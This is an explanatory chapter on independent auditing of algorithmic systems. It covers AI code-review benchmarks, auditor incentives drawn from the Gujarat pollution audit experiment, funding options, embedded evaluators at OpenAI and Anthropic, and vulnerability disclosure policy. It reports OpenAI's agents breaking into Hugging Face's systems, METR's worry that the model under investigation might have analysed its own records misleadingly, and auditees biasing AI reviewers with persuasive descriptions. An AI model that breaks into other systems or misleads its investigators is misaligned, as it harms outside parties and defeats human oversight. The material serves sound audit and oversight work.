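AI tools can now do much of the code review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into widely used programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if an AI judge decided that it had explained the cause of the flaw. The best, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws, and the worst, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Three others did about as well as Grok, including Claude Opus 5.5, which took less than two minutes and cost $0.44 per change.

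An auditor should use more than one model. Three of the leading models together found about 90% of the flaws, though all eight models missed 23 of them. In 68% of misses, the model had flagged the right file but described the wrong problem. Someone following up such a report might find the real flaw, or might fix the wrong thing and assume the work was done.

Tools sold for security aren't necessarily better than general coding tools. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model did in a general coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent found 7.7 points more, at about ten times the cost.

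These programs are unlike a welfare office's software. The models found nearly three in four of the flaws in how programs handle memory, but only about half of the logic errors, which are likely to matter more in a fraud score. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested somewhat older models on confirmed flaws from Airbnb's own code, many of which involved missing permission checks. The best model found 57% of 40 flaws when it saw the change that had introduced them. Another found 69% of 49 flaws when it had to search the code as it stood just before the repair. Because the samples were so small, the true rates could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

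An auditor can test a tool for finding flaws on a flaw that the auditee has already repaired. The flaw must have been in the code just before the repair and gone just after it, so the auditor can run the tool on the earlier version and see whether it finds the flaw. The result helps show how far to trust the tool on that code.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost, and Yang and colleagues did not measure them. When the security company Theori scanned 28 AI-written applications, it got 8,827 detections. After it removed duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each of the rest, 434 remained, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). People who report vulnerabilities without doing this work leave it to the software's maintainers, as curl's developers found. In response, GitHub now accepts AI-assisted reports about its own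 products only with a working demonstration, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

At GitHub's Security Lab, a researcher checks every finding before sending it to the developers, includes a demonstration and helps with the repair. The developers fix 95% of the reported flaws. The team has also found that too many instructions can make newer models less creative, so it drops any that don't improve the results.

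Audits still need people where the answer isn't in the code. Theori's technical chief, Andrew Wesie, gives the example of a server that an attacker can overload. To recognise the flaw, a reviewer has to know how many requests the service should handle, and often nobody has written that down. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on programs that manage money on blockchains, recommends using the agents as a first filter. The agents did better when human auditors told them how the system was meant to work.

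An auditee can also mislead an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite research in which a persuasive description of a code change biased an AI's review. An auditor can test for this by removing the descriptions and comments from a copy of the code and comparing the AI's findings on the two versions.

The function that dropped data in New York's DNA software would be a good test for an AI reviewer, because it worked as its programmer intended. A tool that looked only for security flaws would probably not have reported it. If the auditor gave a current model both the code and the lab's published method, and asked for every difference between them, the model might well find the function in minutes, since such models are good at spotting inconsistencies. Someone who understands DNA evidence would still have to decide whether dropping the data was acceptable and whether the courts should have known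 about it.

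## Choosing and paying an independent auditor

An auditor who finds that a city's fraud score treats single parents unfairly may lose future work by reporting it if the city chose the auditor, pays the fee and will decide whom to hire next year. This pressure can distort the report even without a bribe, because the auditor may give the city the benefit of the doubt on close questions or spend less time looking for problems.

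A company can also shop for a favourable auditor, which works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system is borderline and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of passing it. A company that can sound out three auditors before hiring one has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of finding at least one who would pass it.

In most industries, the firm being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently, so they set one up for their study *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

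### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Safeguards limited a firm to three years in a row at the same factory and a team to 15 factories a year, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence.

Even so, factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

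The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Factories in the old system paid 24,000 on average.
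3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories in the old system. These were the results there for dust and soot from boilers:

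| Readings in the old system | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The auditors seem to have invented readings just under the limit, perhaps because these attract less attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, they reported that factories met the limit 29 percentage points more often than re-checks found. The new system reduced that gap by about 80%, to 5 points. Audit firms that worked in both systems reported more violations in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining it.

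About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the penalties, since the regulator usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its power when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

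The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Re-checks do little if factories can still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

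### What may not carry over to AI

An AI audit involves more judgment than an emissions test, which a second laboratory can check by measuring the same chimney and comparing the result with a legal limit. AI auditors must decide which groups to compare, for example, and two honest, competent auditors may disagree. Re-checks will therefore work best where the method is fixed in advance, as it is for the flag rates in the specimen scope. AI systems are easier to re-check than factories in one way, because a second auditor can rerun a test on the same fingerprinted model and files, while emissions vary from week to week.

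Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. An auditor who earns more when the re-checker agrees has a reason to run only standard tests, since the re-checker may not repeat an unusual one. A fund could avoid this by cutting an auditor's pay only when someone following the auditor's instructions can't reproduce the result.

Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms able to do the same job, whereas few organisations can audit the most capable AI models. Auditors may need weeks to learn how a complex system works, so it may be better to assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. The regulator's power also mattered in Gujarat, and an honest report may change nothing if nobody can penalise a city for a biased score.

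The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Changing who paid also didn't get factories that avoided audits altogether to submit to them. In both systems, roughly three in ten factories filed no report in a given year.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having auditees pay their auditors but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. In January 2026 they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of that year.

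| Who pays | Who usually picks the auditor | Main weakness | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee | The auditor wants to be rehired | Gujarat's old system, at about 24,000 rupees an audit |
| An industry levy | The fund that collects it | The industry may gain control of the fund | US public companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors |
| A public agency | The agency | It may go easy on other parts of government | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, with more than €20 million invested by late 2024 |
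| Philanthropy | The donor or a go-between | Donors choose the subjects and can stop giving | OSTIF's audit of VeraCrypt, with $25,000 from one donor |
| Crowdfunding | The organisers | Only well-known systems attract enough donors | TrueCrypt, at more than $70,000 |
| An insurer | The insurer | It cares mainly about losses it has to cover | The US electrical testing laboratory that insurers backed in 1894 |

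#### When nobody pays

The Heartbleed flaw, which went unnoticed in OpenSSL's public code for two years, shows what can happen when nobody pays for an audit. OpenSSL encrypts traffic for much of the web, and a server running it would send back a short test message it received from another computer. The sender also stated the message's length, and the server didn't check that figure. Someone could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

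The missing check needed only a few lines of code. One other developer had reviewed the change that introduced the flaw and missed the error. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw in 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. After the discovery, technology companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

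#### Crowdfunding and open-source funds

TrueCrypt was a popular disk encryption program with anonymous developers. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks raised fears that intelligence agencies had weakened encryption software, the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security engineer Kenneth White collected more than $70,000 from the public for an audit. The security company iSEC Partners examined the Windows driver and the code that starts the computer, and reported 11 flaws in April 2014, none of them highly severe. A second team studied the cryptography and reported four more flaws a year later. Neither team found a deliberate backdoor.

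TrueCrypt's developers abandoned the program between the two reports, so the second team's findings were useful mainly to people who continued it under other names. Later in 2015 a Google researcher found a serious flaw in the Windows driver, which the first team had examined. The donors had paid for one careful review, with no arrangement for repairs or repeat audits.

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, organises security audits of open-source software. It raises the money, selects a security firm and manages the work, so the software's developers don't pay the people who judge their code. In 2016 the search engine DuckDuckGo gave OSTIF $25,000 towards an audit of VeraCrypt, TrueCrypt's best-known successor. The auditors found eight critical flaws.

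Larger funds now support continuing work as well as single audits. Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega in 2022 with $5 million, and it gave its first grant, $300,000, to Node.js, which runs many web servers. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began the same year with money from the economics ministry, also pays developers to maintain widely used software.

These funds concentrate on the security of software that many organisations share. They don't usually pay for behaviour audits, and are unlikely to pay for work on a single city's fraud score. The closest equivalent is non-profit journalism, such as Lighthouse Reports' two years of work on Rotterdam's model, but journalists choose their own subjects and nobody has to give them access.

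#### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US non-profit that promotes audits of the companies building the most capable AI models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded it and announced its launch in January 2026. According to Kahn (2026; *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*), it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The $13 million target works out to about $460,000 per staff member per year, including costs other than salaries. AVERI develops standards and plans pilot projects, but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

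AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to avoid ties in a small field. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money. The donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and would benefit from more audits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. AVERI publishes this list, so readers can judge the ties for themselves.

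#### Insurers

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of honest audits. In 1894 American fire insurers backed a laboratory that tested electrical equipment and later became Underwriters Laboratories. Brundage told Kahn that insurers could similarly require an audit before covering a business that depends on AI.

An insurer's audit suits a chat assistant whose maker might face large lawsuits. It suits a city's fraud score less well, because most wrongly accused claimants never sue, so the harm to them costs the insurer nothing. The insurer's auditor might conclude that the city is unlikely to lose in court without checking whether the score is fair.

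### A levy for 20 systems

Suppose 20 welfare offices each use a fraud score, and a law makes them pay into a common fund. The fund approves five audit firms and randomly assigns each firm four offices to audit, excluding any office the firm has ties to. Each audit follows the 12-week specimen scope and takes two people. At a hypothetical rate of €3,000 per person per week, the flat fee per audit is €72,000.

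| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 20 × €72,000 | €1,440,000 |
| Re-checks of 20% of the audits | 4 × €36,000 | €144,000 |
| Secure rooms and computers | 20 × €5,000 | €100,000 |
| Two staff to run the fund | 2 × €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Reserve for audits that need more time | | €116,000 |
| **Total** | | **€2,000,000** |

The average levy is €100,000 per system, which a small office might struggle to pay. The fund could charge by the number of people scored instead. If the 20 systems score 2 million people in total, the charge is €1 per person, and an office with 30,000 recipients, like Rotterdam's, pays €30,000.

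The re-checks take up just 7% of the budget, but they deter cheating only if getting caught is expensive. If each firm makes a 15% profit, its four audits earn it €43,200 a year. If the fund drops a firm for one year when a re-check exposes a false report, a firm that falsifies one report has a 20% chance of losing that €43,200. The expected loss is €8,640, so a secret payment of €10,000 from the auditee would be worth the risk. If the fund drops the firm for five years instead, the expected loss rises to €43,200.

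With four re-checks for five firms, at least one firm also goes unchecked each year. A fifth re-check would cost €36,000 and let the fund check one randomly chosen audit from each firm.

The offices shouldn't control the fund's board. If they did, they could replace a strict fund with a lenient one, just as a single client replaces a strict auditor.

### Safeguards when the auditee still pays

Few systems have such a fund behind them, so most auditees will go on choosing and paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to limit the damage:

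- Auditors disclose their financial and advisory ties, ideally in a public register. Lead auditors hold no shares in the auditee, and other team members declare any they have.
- Contracts use standard terms for access, independence and reporting, so that a company can't look for an auditor who will accept weaker ones.
- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period before working on that company's audits.
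- Audit firms don't sell consulting to the companies they audit, and they avoid depending on one client for much of their income.
- A separate body inspects the auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created such a board for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

The EU's Digital Services Act already makes some rules of this kind compulsory for the largest online platforms. Other fields commonly limit a firm's income from one client to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Under a 15% limit, a firm that charges €72,000 for an audit needs at least €480,000 in total annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit.

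The contract should also forbid any payment that depends on the result, but the auditor may still expect future work to depend on the result. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the audit report could name every auditor the company approached and explain why the company didn't hire the others. A reader who learns that two firms withdrew after seeing the terms will treat a favourable report with more caution.

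Gujarat's experience is a reason not to expect too much from such rules. The state already had licensing, limits on repeat audits and severe penalties on paper, but auditors still falsified reports on a large scale. Independent re-checks are the most valuable addition, and the audited organization can pay for them without choosing who does them. For example, a city could pay the national audit office to choose part of the audit and repeat it.

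### Competence and the shortage of auditors

An independent auditor needs to understand the system to be useful. Auditing a fraud score takes someone who can handle the statistics, someone who can read the code and someone who knows how caseworkers make decisions. These people aren't especially rare, but one firm may not employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

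The shortage is much worse for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of these models. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, had about 15 to 20 staff, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Kahn points out that the companies being audited often hire away qualified auditors.

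Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many experts have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties. That is reasonable if the audit report discloses the person's ties and someone else checks the work.

Before listing candidate auditors, a city can test them on a fault it has already repaired, just as an auditor can test an AI code reviewer. The test also lets new firms prove themselves without many past clients, which would help the pool of auditors grow.

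### Grading an audit by its weakest element

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each of three kinds of auditor independence from 0 to 3, whereas people usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Kind of independence | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The organisation reviews itself | Someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
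| What the auditor's AI tools share with the system | The same model | The check relies on no trained model, as when a person repeats a calculation |
| Who could have altered the evidence | The system under audit | Nobody without detection, because attested hardware produced the records |

A separate organisation that the auditee pays gets a 2 for control. Records that only the operator could alter get a 1 for evidence.

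An AI auditor and a system that share a model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they always miss the same faults, in which case the auditor catches nothing the system misses. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps very little. With a correlation of ρ between each pair, n auditors are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

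The rubric can help a city decide where to spend money. Suppose the city pays an outside statistician to recalculate the fraud score by conventional methods from logs the city controls. The audit gets 2 for control, 3 for tools and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 1. A levy would raise control to 3 but leave the overall grade at 1. Recording the logs' fingerprints in an independently witnessed public log would raise evidence, and therefore the overall grade, to 2, probably for much less money.

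However, a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence aren't necessarily equally good, and an audit with three 1s gets the same overall grade as one with a single 1 and two 3s. A report should therefore give all three grades. The paper's most striking result is that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, not from real audits.

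### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

An auditor can depend on an auditee without taking a fee. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

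| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days at first, then two return visits at OpenAI's invitation, for a total of six days |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI requested |
| Outside the scope | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |
| Data | About 1,300 records of agents' work and other data that OpenAI supplied. The researchers could request more, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves |
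| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in general. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis |

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. Their private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public one. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

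Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the wider episode lasted two months. The agreed period was actually 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators read came from its last week. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. Both critics want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, like the one that investigates plane crashes.

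METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its team worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data when the first set was inadequate. In Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls this an excellent precedent.

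OpenAI didn't have to let the investigators in, and they learned far more than they could have from outside. But an auditor who hopes for another invitation has much the same incentive to please the company as a Gujarat auditor who hoped to be rehired. A legal right of access would remove that incentive, but refusing a fee doesn't.

By Ghanem and Al-Bander's rubric, the investigation would also score poorly for evidence, because OpenAI selected and supplied the records. It would score worst for tools, because the team had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. METR warns that it couldn't rule out deliberately misleading analysis. Readers can have more confidence in the findings that people checked by hand.

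### Embedded evaluators and distant ones

Some AI companies now let evaluators work inside them for weeks or months. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer why a test was dropped, and may notice problems that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. But the evaluator also eats lunch with the engineers, works on the company's equipment and may come to see things as the engineers do.

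Auditors given deeper access have sometimes been able to publish less. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which stayed on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

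In November, OpenAI agreed longer placements with METR and three other organisations. The terms for Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

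Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose other business as well as its audit fee if it upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

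A company with a complex, fast-changing system could use both an embedded team and a distant auditor. The team would work at the company for a year and then hand over to another, so that its members don't grow too close to the staff. The distant auditor, whom the company didn't choose, would repeat a random sample of the team's tests in a secure room. A city with a small fraud-scoring model doesn't need an embedded team, because an outsider can examine the whole model within the 12 weeks of an ordinary audit.

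## Reporting, repairing and checking again

After the 12 weeks in the specimen scope, the auditor has findings and the city is still using the same fraud score. What happens next depends on who learns of the findings, how soon, and whether anyone has to act on them.

### What goes into the report

The report answers each question in the scope, but the people who repair the system need more detail. Anthropic's record of each flaw its AI models find in open-source software is a useful pattern. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), each record includes the exact version of the code, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, and separate severity ratings from the AI and an outside security firm. A programmer who has never spoken to the finder can use the record to confirm the flaw.

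A finding about a fraud score can be just as specific. This one is invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | In 2025 the score flagged 32% of innocent single parents and 20% of innocent couples. The ratio is 1.6 (plausible range 1.38 to 1.85), and the agreed limit was 1.25. |
| Evidence | 1,090 innocent people in each group, all from random investigations |
| Version | Version 3, with the fingerprints of its code, weights and settings |
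| How to reproduce it | The auditor's script, and a list of case numbers kept in the secure room |
| Harm | 12 more needless investigations per 100 innocent single parents than per 100 innocent couples |
| Severity | High according to the auditor, medium according to the city |
| Repair | The head of the welfare office must correct or suspend the score within 30 days |
| Reply | The city's answer, in full |

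The auditor can state what a repair must achieve but shouldn't design it, because the same auditor may have to check it later.

### Who gets the report, and what it may leave out

| Part of the report | Who gets it at once | What the public version may omit | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, criteria and conclusions | Everyone | Nothing | |
| What the auditor asked for and didn't get | Everyone | Nothing | |
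| Error rates by group | Everyone | Figures for groups of fewer than 10 people | Permanently |
| Ways to game the score | The city and its regulator | Which change to a claim beats the score | Until the city changes the rule |
| Security flaws | Whoever has to fix them | Technical details | Until a fix or an agreed deadline |
| Individual files | Nobody outside the secure room | Everything | Permanently |

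The contract should set the publication date before anyone knows the results. The city can request cuts, giving a reason for each. The arbitrator named in the scope settles disputes, and the report marks every cut. Without an arbitrator, the auditee makes the final decision, as OpenAI did over the public report on its agents. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on the day the city receives it. If the full text comes out later, anyone can check that it hasn't been changed since that day.

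Most findings about behaviour are useless to attackers, so delaying their publication protects only the auditee. If a city investigates 1,000 people a year, a 90-day delay means about 250 more investigations based on a score the city knows is biased. Two weeks is long enough for the city to correct factual errors in the draft.

### When to publish a security flaw

Security flaws are harder to report. Someone who publishes the details at once (full disclosure) warns users and puts pressure on the vendor, but also tells attackers about an unfixed flaw. With coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay.

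*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that became public in these different ways. Full disclosure didn't change the total volume of attacks, but the attacks came earlier and reached more of the potential targets, especially when people were reporting many other flaws.

Earlier attacks can do more harm even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose a flaw attracts 1,000 attacks under either coordinated or full disclosure, and most users have installed the fix after 30 days. If 200 attacks come in those 30 days under coordinated disclosure and 500 under full disclosure, full disclosure exposes users to 300 more attacks that could succeed. The result about busy periods also matters for 2026. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities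 discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

However, the study predates AI tools that find flaws, and those tools weaken the case for long delays. A delay helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and people using similar tools now often find the same one. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Google's Project Zero team and Anthropic, both influential in finding flaws, shortened their deadlines in November 2026.

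Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and published the details 30 days after a fix that met the deadline. It now publishes them a fixed number of days after its report to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. According to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, the number is 90 for now, drops to 60 in February 2027, and reaches 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Here is when the details of a serious flaw would come out under each policy, counting from the day of the report:

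| Fix available | Project Zero, old policy | Project Zero now | Project Zero from 2028 | Anthropic from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 50 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, 17 days before the fix | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30, 53 days before the fix | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

The two disagree about what to do once a fix is out. Anthropic normally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Silvanovich argues that this wait creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. She is probably right about skilled attackers. The wait may still delay less skilled ones, but many users will remain exposed when it ends, because organisations take well over 30 days on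 average to install a patch.

Anthropic and Project Zero also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws and usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating when it differs from its own, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines, arguing that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

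Vendors told Project Zero that strict deadlines could lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. They also warned that some companies might stop trying if they knew they couldn't meet the deadline. Project Zero is therefore phasing in its new limits. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

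A middle course is to announce quickly that a flaw exists without describing it. In a trial, Project Zero began naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). An auditor can do the same for a city's system, so that residents know a repair is due. Thirty days should usually be enough for a city to repair a fraud score it runs itself, but a supplier to forty cities may need longer to reach them all.

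### 5,087 reports and 629 repairs

Short deadlines work only if someone can make the repairs in time. Since late 2025 Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in widely used open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models suspected, before any check |
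| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms tried to reproduce the flaw |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The flaw was real, though it might be a duplicate or one the maintainer won't fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | A firm checked the flaw and wrote the report |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Maintainers got the finding without that check, so some may be false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
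| Patched | 629 | A fix appeared after the report, though users may not have installed it |

The 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are, because the total includes recent reports that nobody has had time to fix. Suppose Anthropic sent 1,000 reports at the end of each month and maintainers fixed every flaw after exactly three months. At the end of six months they would have fixed 3,000 of 6,000, or 50%, without having neglected any.

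But recent reports can't account for the whole backlog. Anthropic had already sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed fewer than 40% of them more than five months later. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the true ceiling could be a little higher.)

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, gives other reasons for the low number of patches. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably undercounts patches. Others have more reports than they can handle, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. The update also says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slowest repairs.

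Deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability often takes longer than fixing it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data transfer tool curl, says in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the decision takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. Companies that repair their own code can move faster than volunteers. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A city with a single fraud score is in a similar position if it employs someone who can change the software.

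### Secrecy and the ledger of hashes

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but that reason doesn't cover everything it left out. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity pointed out that Anthropic published severity ratings without the measurements behind them. Anthropic also hadn't revealed ten findings that were past its own 90-day deadline. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the criticism about deadlines has held up. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline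 and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, though deadlines put little pressure on maintainers if the finder doesn't enforce them.

Anthropic lets outsiders check some of its claims later. For each finding, it puts the details in a file and lists only the file's hash and a date in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can check it against the hash. Unlike a secret threshold, the file doesn't need a random string added before hashing, because nobody could guess so much technical detail in full.

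The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants proof of timing has to save copies of the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public never learns what it was. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not that the flaw is real.

### Too many reports at curl

curl has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. It used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, and AI made it cheap to invent them. Suppose one invented report in 100 earns $1,000. The sender makes $10 on average for a minute's work, and the maintainers lose several hours to each report. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, the junk became so intense that curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the website through which it received reports,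 but returned in March without offering rewards.

The junk reports have since almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI was involved in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months, and that these reports are typically accurate. Ending the rewards probably helped, but it's hard to tell how much because AI models were also improving.

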